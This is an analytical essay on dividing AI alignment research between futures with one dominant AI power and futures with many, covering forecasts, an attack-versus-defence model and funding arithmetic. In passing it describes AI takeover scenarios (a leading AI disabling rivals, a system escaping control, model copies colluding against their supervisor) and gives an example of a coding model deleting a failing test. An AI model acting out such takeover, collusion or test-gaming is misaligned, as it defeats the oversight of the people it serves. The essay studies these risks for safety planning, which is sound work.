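# Dividing alignment research between futures with one powerful AI and futures with many

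## What does it mean to hedge alignment research between one powerful AI and many?

Alignment research is work on making artificial intelligence do what people want it to do. Some of it is useful however AI develops. Some is useful mainly if one AI system, or one organisation that controls such systems, becomes far more powerful than everyone else. Other work is useful mainly if power is spread over many systems with different owners. Nobody knows which of these will happen, but funders and researchers have to decide which work to support before they find out.

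Suppose a funder has $10 million and three proposals. One team wants to detect whether a model is hiding its intentions from its developer. Another wants to work out how AI agents belonging to rival governments could make promises that the other side can check. A third wants to study what happens when thousands of copies of the same model work together and all make the same mistake. Detecting hidden intentions looks useful in almost any future. Checkable promises are very useful in a world of rivals, but almost useless once one side has won. The project on copies is harder to place, because studying many systems doesn't make it specific to a world with many powers. The funder will probably say that it wants to hedge, which could mean any of several quite different policies.

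### The terms

Polarity is the number of independent centres of power once AI is very capable. In a unipolar future, one AI system, or one actor controlling such systems, has decisive power over events. For example, one company's AI might get so far ahead that no government can refuse the company's terms. In a multipolar future, several AI systems or their owners hold comparable power and none can dictate to the rest. American, Chinese and European systems might be about equally able, for instance, so that each could block the others.

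The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein instead count superintelligences, meaning AI systems far more capable than people. In *The Polarity Problem*, they ask how likely it is that a single superintelligence will shape the future, given that at least one strategic, power-seeking general AI exists. That question mostly leaves out a dictator with an obedient AI. This seems too narrow for choosing research, because a project on checkable promises between rivals is equally useless whether a human or an AI has a monopoly on power.

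The older term "singleton" is broader. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses it for any world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can fend off every threat to its own supremacy and control things like taxation and territory. Examples include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that everyone adopts and enforces on everyone else. A singleton can therefore form through agreement among many powers. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that civilisation would eventually form one, but someone can accept that and still expect a long multipolar period first, so any estimate of the odds needs to specify a date.

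Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If a system went from the level of an ordinary programmer to outclassing every laboratory on Earth within a month, that would be a fast (or "hard") takeoff; the same climb over fifteen years would be a slow (or "soft") one. People often run fast takeoff and unipolar future together, because a leader who pulls away quickly leaves rivals little time to catch up. They are separate questions, though, and the historian Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, keeps them separate: he lists whether a global hegemon would emerge from a soft takeoff as something still to be answered. (Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the word more narrowly again. Their takeoff ends once an AI is acting freely and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence, which might happen well before superintelligence.)

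A decisive strategic advantage would make a future unipolar. This is Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other resources big enough for complete world domination, so being the strongest is not enough if the others together can still resist. The standard examples are all disputed. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader offered Cortés and Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire with a few hundred men. Others objected that disease and large numbers of local allies contributed much to those victories, and another reader replied that an AI trying to take over would recruit local allies too. Readers also discussed the American nuclear monopoly of 1945. Sceptics pointed out that the Soviet Union had already survived losing a huge part of its territory and industry to Germany, so the destruction of a few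 cities might not have defeated it. KatjaGrace added that the United States was a large fraction of the world to begin with, and that a small group inside the bomb project could hardly have taken over the same way.

A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts, such as a hospital whose AI orders its supplies. Single-agent alignment is research on making one system do what its principal intends, for instance getting a coding model to fix a bug instead of deleting the test that exposes it. Multi-agent safety is research on harms that arise when several systems interact. The usual example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms helped cause a sudden plunge in the American stock market.

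Cooperative AI is research on helping AI systems, and people through them, find and keep mutually beneficial agreements. For example, two shipping companies' agents might agree to share a berth, with neither able to back out once the other has paid. The field overlaps heavily with multi-agent safety but differs from it because successful cooperation can harm others, as when two sellers' agents agree to raise prices at their customers' expense. In practice the boundary is loose. In its *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks applicants for an interest in "multi-agent/cooperation problems involving AI systems", which covers nearly all of both fields.

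### Who delegates to what

The most widely used classification of this research comes from Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They treat the use of AI as delegation, in which people hand a task to a machine, and they sort research by how many people (or institutions) and how many AI systems are involved. Their labels always put the human side first.

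| Cell | Example | Research directions listed, with one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Single/single | A manager hands her correspondence to one AI assistant | 12, including systems that accept correction and shutdown |
| Single/multi | One company runs a fleet of AI agents | 8, including making messages between machines readable to people |
| Multi/single | Several governments jointly oversee one AI system | 5, including ways for the overseers to confer without the system listening |
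| Multi/multi | Rival firms' agents trade with one another | 4, including stable outcomes that leave humans alive and in place |

Critch and Krueger put each research direction in the earliest cell where it would help, so more directions appear at the top of the table. The falling numbers in the right-hand column therefore don't measure importance. They decline to rank the directions, but they do observe that most technical research on catastrophic AI risk up to 2020 had focused on the single/single case.

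A "single" principal can be an institution, provided it is organised enough that an AI system could treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger leave open the research question of when it is reasonable to treat a ministry or a company with a divided board this way. The question matters because the creators of a powerful system may well act as one until they succeed and then disagree about what to do with it.

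That falling-out is one of four ways Critch and Krueger say the single/single case becomes more complicated. Outsiders will also want a share of control over such a consequential system. The creators have a commercial reason to copy the system and sell it, and other research groups have strong reasons to reproduce its abilities. Their conclusion, the multiplicity thesis, is that soon after anyone learns to delegate effectively to one powerful AI, there will probably be incentives for more people to share control of it, for more such systems to appear, or both.

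All four incentives are plausible, so the multiplicity thesis is a good reason to expect many systems and many people who want a say in them. It is a much weaker reason to expect that nobody will dominate, because polarity is about power, not incentives. A developer with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse to share its system and stop anyone else from building one.

Critch and Krueger don't claim to know how well people would cope with many powerful AIs. One reason for optimism is that governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, only 14 years after scientists found that CFCs damage the ozone layer. Reasons for pessimism include the flash crash and the First World War, in which generals used outdated tactics against modern weapons. Critch and Krueger make the value judgement that it is wise to think through the multi/multi case in technical detail before the world needs the answers.

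Projects in different cells of the grid affect one another, which complicates a hedge because work on one problem can change the risk of another. Critch and Krueger expect discoveries about one system to help with understanding several. But deployment can create new problems, as when a breakthrough in single/single delegation leads several companies to release powerful assistants, each serving a different client, and so creates a multi/multi problem before anyone understands how such assistants interact.

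### Many agents can still mean one power

The grid's top row does not stand for unipolar futures, nor its bottom row for multipolar ones. Reading it that way is probably the most common mistake in discussions of the subject.

The number of AI systems doesn't determine whether a future is unipolar or multipolar. If a company runs ten thousand copies of its model and can dictate to everyone else, the future is unipolar despite having many agents. Two hostile states with one enormous AI system each would make a multipolar future with only two agents. Bostrom made the same point about singletons, which he thought could contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. The number of principals doesn't determine this either. A billion people might each have a personal agent while one company runs all of the agents and could change their behaviour overnight.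 That future is multi/multi on the grid, but its distribution of power looks much more unipolar than multipolar.

Funders have begun to draw part of this distinction. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 call for research proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners, distinguishes teams of agents that one principal directs from emerging ecosystems in which different principals' agents interact. It describes most present-day cases as teams, but seeks research on the ecosystems. The dangers it lists are collusion, conflict, destabilising dynamics, "emergent agency" (a group behaving like an agent in its own right) and new kinds of security hole.

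Several of these dangers can arise with only one principal. Copies of one model could collude against the person supervising them. One copy's error could spread through the whole team, and a flaw that lets an attacker into one copy will usually let him into all of them. Agents that share an owner and a goal have much less reason for conflict, however. The third proposal on the funder's desk concerns copies that fail together, which is multi-agent safety research that would be useful in both unipolar and multipolar futures. So a funder can't tell from the label "multi-agent" which future a project serves, and has to ask whether the harm requires principals with different aims and comparable power.

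The distinction between one AI and many blurs further if "one powerful AI" turns out to be made up of many systems. One of the papers behind the 2026 call, from Google DeepMind, is about the possibility that very capable AI will first appear as a coordinated network of specialised systems, none of which is generally intelligent on its own.

### Three policies called hedging

Most people take hedging to mean splitting the budget. The funder gives, say, $7 million to projects that would be useful in a unipolar future and $3 million to projects that would be useful in a multipolar one, so some of the money is well spent whichever future arrives. Critch and Krueger mean something similar by a "hedged portfolio". The motivations for some of their 29 research directions conflict with the motivations for others, which they say is at best a reason to pursue a mixture and at worst a sign that some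 directions are harmful enough that people should stop pursuing them. Two grants form a hedge in this sense only if they are useful in different circumstances, so a funder who backs two rival methods for aligning a single system has diversified without hedging between unipolar and multipolar futures.

A funder could instead put all $10 million into polarity-robust research, meaning work whose value stays high in both futures. The project on hidden intentions is a candidate. The funder would then hardly need to know the odds of each future. But a project that does fairly well in both futures may do worse in each than a project specialized for that future, and if the specialized project's advantage is large enough, the robust choice is a poor one.

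The funder can also keep its options open by spending perhaps $1 million on a few doctoral students and a shared test environment for multi-agent experiments, and holding back the rest until it is clearer how many powerful systems there will be. This only works if the funder finds out early enough to act. Training a researcher takes years, so in a fast takeoff the funder might learn the answer and have nobody to hire.

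The policies can be combined, and most funders probably do some of each without saying so. Knowing which one an argument supports is still useful, because new evidence affects each one differently. If a multipolar future starts to look more likely, someone splitting a budget should move money toward work on that future, someone who bought only robust work can mostly carry on, and someone holding money back has to decide whether to spend it now.

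Hedging also differs from steering, which means trying to change which future arrives. A hedge addresses the uncertainty that remains after any steering. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, for example, propose steering. They tentatively judge multipolar outcomes safer for humanity and recommend interventions meant to make such outcomes more likely, though they note that readers who disagree can reverse every recommendation.

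### How the question arose

For a long time the multipolar case was a side topic. Bostrom gave it one chapter of fifteen in *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that brought AI risk to a wide readership. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 17*, from the same reading group, the first part of the chapter was mostly about economics: wages fall to the price of the machines that replace workers, the owners of capital collect nearly all the income, and the population of digital minds grows until resources run short. Bostrom did note that such futures also require a different kind of analysis, of how agents interact. In January 2015 the reading group's organiser warned that the small space given to these outcomes probably didn't reflect any wider consensus, and named the economist Robin Hanson as perhaps the most vocal proponent of the view that they are more likely. Later that month AI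 Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, held a workshop with Hanson. It produced a list of projects on how multipolar scenarios might come about, what would happen in them and how to make them safe.

By 2017 this had become an argument about where effort should go. Some effective altruists, who try to work out where money and time do the most good, complained that controlling a single superintelligence had received far more attention than it deserved, and that hardly anyone was studying futures with many agents. They wanted the next researcher to study those futures. Others quickly objected that many superintelligent systems were already the default expectation, and that the case for alignment had never depended on there being only one.

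In 2021 the same puzzle came up among people who had planned for years around a fast takeoff and a single winner. They were starting to find a slow takeoff with many actors plausible, but had much less idea what to do about it. Their old priorities were to get the top laboratories worried about safety and to solve alignment as rigorously as possible, since there would be only one try. With many actors and more than one try, they worried more that competitors would cut corners to keep up with each other. One reply, however, was that alignment research should top the list of priorities in both scenarios.

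Opinion has not moved steadily in one direction since. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* (2025) was written as a corrective, arguing that most plausible scenarios for the early arrival of human-level AI still leaned unipolar, either because governments would absorb the labs or work closely with them, or because a single system would escape control. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) said the company had spent the past decade on individual models, and announced up to $10 million, with four partners, for research on how large numbers of agents behave together.

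## How likely is each outcome, and can research change the odds?

Very few people have published a probability for a unipolar future. The main public forecast comes from Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions. Its question *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) will resolve as yes if more than half of the world's output "can be attributed to the single most powerful AI system" within five years of the first deployment of transformative AI. Transformative AI here means AI that pushes economic growth to 20–30% a year.

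The pooled forecast was 45% at some point around 2024. A reading from February 2025 or earlier was 50%, from 54 forecasters, with a range of 17% to 74%. The latest public reading on Metaculus, from November 2025 or earlier, was 33%, from 59 forecasters. With so few forecasters, a handful of people can cause a drop that large.

The question's wording is a bigger problem. If one government controlled three AI systems that each produced a fifth of world output, it could dominate everyone, but the question would resolve as no. The question might resolve as yes if every country rented the same model, even if no country could dictate to the others. Dominating the world seems easier if no single system has to produce half of its output, so the chance of a unipolar future is probably somewhat higher than the Metaculus figure.

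### Why one power might pull ahead

Suppose two developers improve their AI at the same rate, but one is four months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader's system is about 1.26 times as capable as its rival's, which hardly matters. If AI takes over the research and capability doubles every month, a four-month lead makes it 16 times as capable. These numbers are only an illustration, because capability has no natural unit. This is why people who expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster, tend to expect a single winner.

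In Bostrom's version, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss, a project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. The project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to AI that does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. It therefore reaches strong superintelligence three months before the rival reaches the self-improvement stage.

*AGI and World Government* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very capable AI, describes how the first project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at every kind of thinking) could become a world government without intending to. The project's board decides whom the AGI obeys. If an intelligence explosion follows, the board soon controls a superintelligence that might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other militaries and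 stop anyone else from building a rival. The likelihood of this depends on how fast the explosion is, how long it lasts and how far the project can manage without outside suppliers. Forethought doesn't claim to know any of these, but it argues that nobody can rule out the extreme case.

Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to end up in this position, because its own government starts with far more force and can step in. This does little to rule out a unipolar future, since the government may keep whatever it takes from the company. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a possible legal route for the US government. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can compel companies to accept defence contracts and can control the distribution of essential supplies. Applying that power to AI chips might amount to a ban on large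 training runs outside a government project, without formal nationalisation. Whether this would survive Congress and the courts is disputed, and Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on how likely any of it is.

Computing power is already concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, finds that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on such companies for computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 10–15% of the world total at the end of 2025. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that the largest two or three developers will each use 15–20% by December 2027. These figures are better evidence that there will be a few powers than that there will be one.

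### Why several might survive

If each further improvement takes more research than the last, progress slows and a four-month lead matters less. The follower can also copy methods that the leader had to discover, hire the leader's staff, or train on the answers of the leader's models. In one of the possible aftermaths of AGI that Forethought describes, bottlenecks are severe and competitors soon catch up.

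Rising costs may not leave just one developer either. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) accepts that expensive training runs will reduce the number of projects, but points out that if revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, a second project can still cover that cost with half the revenue. Competition law also works against monopolies.

Models that anyone can download give everyone else a minimum level of AI capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, stresses that nobody can recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once a developer publishes them. The institute's concern is misuse, but the same fact limits a leader who wants to stay the only one with powerful AI. The limit is weak because running millions of copies takes a lot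 of chips, and a country without them gets much less out of the same download.

Other states could also resist. They might threaten war, or refuse to supply parts for chip-making, until the leader shares its model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that winning the race would bring complete domination. If it doesn't, the losers can resist, at least jointly, and may catch up later. The paper also warns that states that believe AGI brings domination have a reason to start a war before a rival builds it. The world might therefore stay multipolar because of a catastrophic war.

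### When does a lead become control?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turn these arguments into a model in which the first AI to finish its takeoff tries to disable the second before it can protect itself. Three durations matter: the time *A* that the leader needs to prepare an attack, the time *D* that the laggard needs to prepare a defence, and the lag *L* between them. Measured from the end of the leader's takeoff, the attack is ready at *A* and the defence at *L* + *D*. The outcome is therefore unipolar if

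*A* < *L* + *D*.

The length of the takeoff drops out, because it is assumed to be the same for both. A month-long takeoff and a fifteen-year one give the same result if the other three durations don't change. (In practice they probably would.)

A close race isn't enough to keep the world multipolar. If attack and defence take equally long, the leader wins no matter how small its lead is. The laggard survives only if defence is quicker than attack by more than the lag.

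Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work through an example in which the lag is probably months, while attack and defence take days. They assign a probability to each of the six possible orderings of the three durations. In four of these orderings, the lag or the defence time alone exceeds the attack time, which guarantees a unipolar outcome. These four add up to 92% in the example. The probability of a unipolar outcome is at least that high, because in the other two orderings the lag and the defence time together may still exceed the attack time.

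Other inputs give very different answers. If the average lag is 15 days, an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 3, the attack is on average 12 days too late. With the uncertainty assumed for each number, the chance of a unipolar outcome falls to about 0.3%. The model doesn't settle the odds, but it does show that people who disagree about them should look mainly at how long a decisive attack would take to prepare.

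They provisionally think that attack is probably quicker than both defence and the lag. Their evidence comes from computer security, where an attacker needs to find only one hole that the defender has missed. They acknowledge research suggesting that this advantage may reverse once defenders invest enough to find nearly all the holes.

The leading AI is less likely to beat all its rivals when there are more of them. If it had an independent 90% chance of beating each of five rivals, it would have only a 59% chance of beating all five. An AI that isn't sure it is in the lead also has more reason to defend itself than to attack. Having more rivals and being unsure who leads both make a multipolar outcome more likely, but nobody has the numbers needed to estimate by how much.

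### The frontier in late 2026

Three developers are close together at the top of Artificial Analysis' index, which combines tests of coding, science, knowledge and office work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 points (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*), while OpenAI's best model has about 62 and Google's 60 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The scores change quickly. Google gained ten points in the three weeks after 27 October, when Anthropic had 58, OpenAI 57 and Google 50 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The order also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts OpenAI's model first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance.

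The gaps in computing power are wider, but no developer is far ahead. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates five developers' computing power at the end of 2025 in equivalents of the H100, a standard Nvidia chip.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
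| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranges for the top two overlap so much that either could have been ahead. Anthropic has since been growing faster than OpenAI. Its spending on computing power is rising fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

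Downloadable models are roughly three to seven months behind the leading models, depending on the measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average for the year so far at four months. On hacking skills, AISI found a lag of four to seven months in the summer of 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI measured a lag of six to seven months on the same skills in October.

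Even the size of the gap on a single index can change overnight. When Artificial Analysis replaced several of its tests in October, the distance between the best model and the best open one went from 3 points to 12. Most of the new index relies on private questions or hidden answers. Perhaps the old public tests flattered the open models, or perhaps the new ones cover skills that those models lack. (The open model in that comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro, hadn't actually had its weights released yet.)

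This is decent evidence that no developer's lead has started to compound, but much weaker evidence about the eventual outcome. Public rankings cover only models that developers have chosen to release. A gap of a few weeks could also become decisive if AI research sped up enough, and in the attack-and-defence model even a tiny lead is enough unless defence is quicker. Still, competitors have kept catching up so far, and that pattern would have to break for one developer to win.

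Because the arguments are so evenly matched and the forecasts so limited, it seems hard to defend giving either future less than about a one-in-five chance. Any calculation of how to split a budget should therefore use a wide range of odds.

### Models, companies or states?

"Unipolar" and "multipolar" come from international relations. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Are We Still Counting Tanks?* traces their influential use to Kenneth Waltz, who in 1979 classified the international system by how capabilities were divided among states, much as economists classify a market by its firms' shares. Waltz was counting states, but people often argue about polarity in AI without agreeing on what to count.

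Late 2026 looks extremely multipolar if we count models, since Artificial Analysis ranks 74 of them. If we count companies, there are only three at the top of the rankings, or five that use very large amounts of computing power. The five biggest owners of computing power are a different group, and only Google and Meta are in both groups of five.

Counting states gives a much smaller number. All five developers in Epoch AI's table are American. Chinese companies build many of the best downloadable models, but China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. On AI alone, then, there are at most two poles, the United States and China, and the American lead might persuade some people to count China as only half a pole. If the US government took control of the country's leading developers, several centres of power would become one without any change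 in the number of models.

The number of AI copies is the least useful count, since copies with one owner add no independent power. For now, the actors that can refuse the strongest actor's demands are mostly states, and their ability to refuse still depends much more on armies and economies than on AI.

### One chance in ten, or one AI in ten?

Whether anyone should try to change the odds depends on which future is safer. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new AGI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. On that assumption, they prefer a large population of superintelligences to just one. A single superintelligence would have only a 10% chance of being on our side, whereas about 10% of a large population would be. Humanity would then have some powerful advocates, and might survive as a junior member of a coalition, much as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede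 that a long war between AIs could kill people as bystanders, and that if such wars are likely enough, a single superintelligence might be safer.

Going from "each has a 10% chance" to "10% of them are aligned" requires the systems to succeed or fail largely independently, which is doubtful. If every developer trains its AI with a similar method and that method has a hidden flaw, all the systems may turn out misaligned.

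An example with 20 systems shows how much this matters. The middle row below assumes a 50% chance that one shared cause makes all 20 succeed or fail together. Otherwise, each succeeds or fails independently.

| How the systems' fates are linked | Chance that at least one is aligned | Chance that at least half are aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 88% | Under 0.001% |
| Even chance of one shared cause | 49% | 5% |
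| Completely | 10% | 10% |

If one aligned system out of 20 is enough to protect people, having 20 systems is much safer than having one, provided that their chances of being aligned are independent. If they all share the same flaw, the advantage disappears. But if people need half of the systems on their side, 20 independent systems offer almost no chance of protection, compared with 10% for a single system. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's conclusion therefore depends heavily on how many aligned systems make up a "critical mass", and they don't say how many.

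It could be small, for example because humans might tip the balance in a conflict between two evenly matched AIs by helping the friendlier one. But aligned systems may be somewhat less capable than the others, since alignment puts extra constraints on them. In that case, an aligned 10% of systems would hold less than 10% of the power.

Making systems more independent also has a downside. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that the more AIs differ from one another, the harder it is to align them all with the same strategy. If everyone uses the same method, they risk a common failure, but a single research success could also fix every system at once.

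### Changing the odds

People who prefer a multipolar future can try to bring it about. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest increasing what an AI loses if its attack fails, keeping AIs unsure whether they are in the lead, and giving defenders a head start with tools that find and patch security holes automatically. They are more wary of encouraging extra AGI projects. More projects would shorten the lags between them, but would also make it harder for humanity to decide against building AGI, or to catch and disable a dangerous system.

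One of these proposals could backfire. In their model, AIs can't make deals because neither side can trust the other to keep its word, so uncertainty about who is stronger discourages attacks. Where deals are possible, political scientists often find the opposite, that better information about relative strength helps rivals avoid war. If research on checkable promises succeeds, keeping AIs uncertain about their relative strength might therefore become a mistake. Checkable promises might also give the leader a reason to trade with the laggard instead of attacking it, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think would favour a multipolar outcome. Research on such promises looks like a hedge against a multipolar future, but it could therefore make that future more likely.

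The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds decentralised technology, made a broader case for multipolarity in 2025. It argues that people favour a single project partly because it sounds safer, but haven't examined the dangers of one organisation in control nearly as carefully as the dangers of many. One project is a single point of failure. Foresight would prefer personal AIs that negotiate agreements for their owners, specialised scientific tools instead of general agents, and software built from isolated parts so that a break-in at one doesn't spread. It admits that multipolar futures have their own traps, in which everyone's self-interest leaves everyone worse off, and that they may let small groups do enormous damage. It claims only that these futures deserve more attention, which is easier to accept than the claim that they are safer.

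The case for a centralised project is largely that it would reduce racing and theft. If the West had one AGI project instead of several, its developers would have less reason to cut corners, and a government could guard the model more closely. Pooling the West's chips might also lengthen its lead over China, leaving time to pause when the technology became dangerous. Forethought examined this case in 2024 and found most of it uncertain. China might respond by speeding up or by trying harder to steal the model, and a big government project might be slow. Forethought's best guess was that centralisation would be harmful on balance, because it would concentrate power and make a coup or permanent dictatorship easier.

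That guess depends on how dangerous misaligned AI is. The Forethought researchers put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, which they say is lower than many people estimate. Someone who puts it at 50% might accept a greater risk of dictatorship to get a longer pause, if centralisation would lead to one.

Forethought also proposes ways to prevent a leading project from dominating that don't require breaking it up. A government could require the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and to sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Forethought thinks these measures, together with outside oversight, could make a decisive strategic advantage very unlikely if governments implemented them well. But governments would have to put them in place while they could still enforce them, and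 selling weights to more companies increases the number of places they could be stolen from.

In 2026 Forethought asked what would be desirable if the first AGI project became a world government, and favoured a temporary arrangement run by a coalition of democracies, so that no single leader could take over. But a coalition that includes the whole chip supply chain is also harder for outsiders to resist, so this arrangement might make a unipolar future more likely, even though it makes that future less tyrannical.

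Nobody has measured how much any of these measures would change the odds. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect direct attempts to change attack, defence or lag times to be fairly expensive, with unclear results. Forethought recommends spending less effort on the number of projects and more on making things go well with either one project or several, because it thinks the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement is much larger than the difference between the two arrangements. Its examples include better protection against theft and ways to prevent AIs from having secret loyalties, which would be useful in either case.

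## How can a split of research effort be calculated?

How a funder should divide researchers between the two futures depends on the odds of each future, how much good each kind of research could do, and how quickly extra researchers become less useful. A 60% chance of a unipolar future therefore doesn't mean that 60% of researchers should prepare for one.

### The simplest model

Suppose *x* people do research that helps only in a unipolar future, and *y* people do research that helps only in a multipolar one. (Real projects usually keep some of their value in the other future, but ignoring that makes the arithmetic much easier.) Let *p* be the probability of a unipolar future.

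Suppose also that every doubling of effort does the same amount of good, so that going from 50 people to 100 helps as much as going from 100 to 200. The value of the work then grows with the natural logarithm (ln) of the number of people doing it. Let *a* be the value of doubling the multipolar work in a multipolar future, divided by the value of doubling the unipolar work in a unipolar future. For example, if doubling the unipolar work would cut the risk of catastrophe in a unipolar future by two percentage points, and doubling the multipolar work would cut the risk in a multipolar future by one, then *a* is 0.5.

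The expected value of the whole field's work is then

*V* = *p* ln *x* + (1 − *p*) *a* ln *y*.

One more person adds about *p*/*x* on the unipolar side and (1 − *p*)*a*/*y* on the multipolar side. If one of these is larger, moving someone to that side helps, so they must be equal at the best split. That happens when the unipolar side's share of the researchers is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*a*).

With *p* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, the unipolar share is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. In a field of 600 people, 450 would work on unipolar futures and 150 on multipolar ones.

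Suppose the field actually has 550 people on the unipolar side and 50 on the multipolar side. In the example with percentage points, the next person on the unipolar side would cut the overall risk by about 0.003 points, and the next person on the multipolar side would cut it by about 0.012 points, which is about 3.7 times as much.

These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured *a*, and the headcounts depend on who is counted. But the example shows how far off the inputs would have to be to change the conclusion. The multipolar advantage disappears if *a* falls below about 0.14 while *p* stays at 0.6, or if *p* rises above about 0.85 while *a* stays at 0.5.

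The table gives the best share of research effort for multipolar work at odds from one in five to four in five, the range that seemed defensible earlier.

| Worth of a multipolar doubling | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.1 | 29% | 6% | 2% |
| *a* = 0.5 | 67% | 25% | 11% |
| *a* = 1 | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| *a* = 2 | 89% | 57% | 33% |

Fifty people out of 600 is about 8%, which is too few in ten of the twelve cells. In the other two, *a* is very low. People who argue about the split usually focus much more on *p* than on *a*, but *a* matters at least as much.

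The exact split isn't very important. If 75/25 is best, choosing 70/30 or 80/20 instead does about as much harm as losing 1% of the researchers. Larger errors do more harm. Keeping the field at 550 and 50 is equivalent to losing about 12% of the researchers, and so is moving to an even split. Someone who notices that multipolar work is short of people could therefore easily overcorrect.

Only the average of *p* matters here, because *V* is linear in *p*. A funder who is sure that *p* is 0.6 should choose the same split as one who thinks 0.4 and 0.8 are equally likely. But if the second funder could find out which value is right before spending the money, she would choose either 57/43 or 89/11. Being able to do this would be worth about as much as having 7% more researchers.

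### Why split at all?

In the model, splitting the field makes sense because returns diminish. If the 550th person on a problem were as useful as the first, then with the same inputs, each unipolar researcher would be worth 0.6 and each multipolar researcher 0.2. The whole field should then work on the unipolar side, despite a 40% chance that all of its work would be useless.

This feels reckless to anyone who thinks of a hedge as protection against loss. Karnofsky (2016), in *Worldview Diversification*, an essay on how the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) divided its money, argues that the comparison with investing is misleading. An investor who loses everything is ruined, which is much worse than failing to get richer. A philanthropist who backs the wrong project has done no good, but suffers no extra penalty like bankruptcy. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more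 than one charity?*, adds that even if people may be cautious with their own welfare, they should maximise expected welfare when choosing for others.

The same conclusion follows without settling that argument. If a funder cares only about whether a catastrophe happens, there are just two outcomes, and the better grant is the one that leaves the total probability of catastrophe lower. A cautious funder and a bold one could disagree about this only if they also cared about something else, such as how bad the catastrophe was or whether their own grants made a difference.

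However, diminishing returns do make a funder cautious about money. *Concave and convex altruism*, an essay on how the shape of returns should affect giving, points out that a funder who is neutral about risks to their impact should still turn down many favourable bets with their budget, because the second million dollars does less good than the first.

### Small funders shouldn't copy the best split

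The 75/25 split is for the field as a whole. A funder who doesn't mind whose grants do the good should use her money to move the field towards it.

If a researcher costs $250,000 a year, the funder described at the beginning can pay for 40 people for a year with her $10 million. With 550 people already working on the unipolar side and 50 on the multipolar side, all 40 should go to the multipolar side. Even then, the next multipolar hire would be worth twice as much as the next unipolar one. If she instead split her budget 70/30 in favour of the unipolar side because she thinks a unipolar future is more likely, she would do only about 62% as much good as she would by funding only multipolar work.

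*Giving your all* (Landsburg, 1997) made this argument about ordinary charities, and suggested that people who spread their donations often do it to feel good about giving. *The one charity theorem* gives a short informal proof. A small donation barely changes how useful the next dollar is at any charity. The good it does is therefore roughly the sum of each charity's share multiplied by the value of an extra dollar there. Giving everything to the charity where an extra dollar does the most good maximises that sum. A donor who is unsure which charity that is should still give all the money to their best guess.

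A small funder might still have reason to split if two projects each need a small, known sum to reach a goal, or if a recipient is so small that the donation uses up its best opportunities. In the example, many funders count as small. The multipolar side keeps its advantage until it has about 183 people, so anyone who can pay for fewer than 133 new posts should put them all there. Snowden likewise thinks the best reasons for splitting apply mostly to large grantmakers, and Karnofsky wouldn't recommend his own approach to someone who gives $100,000 a year.

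The advice can go wrong if everyone follows it at once. *Concave and convex altruism* compares donors who face diminishing returns to firms in a market, which find the best opportunities without coordinating. But this works only if donors can see what others have funded. Suppose 30 funders each look at the same figures and hire ten people for the multipolar side. That side now has 350 people, and the next hire is worth nearly twice as much on the unipolar side.

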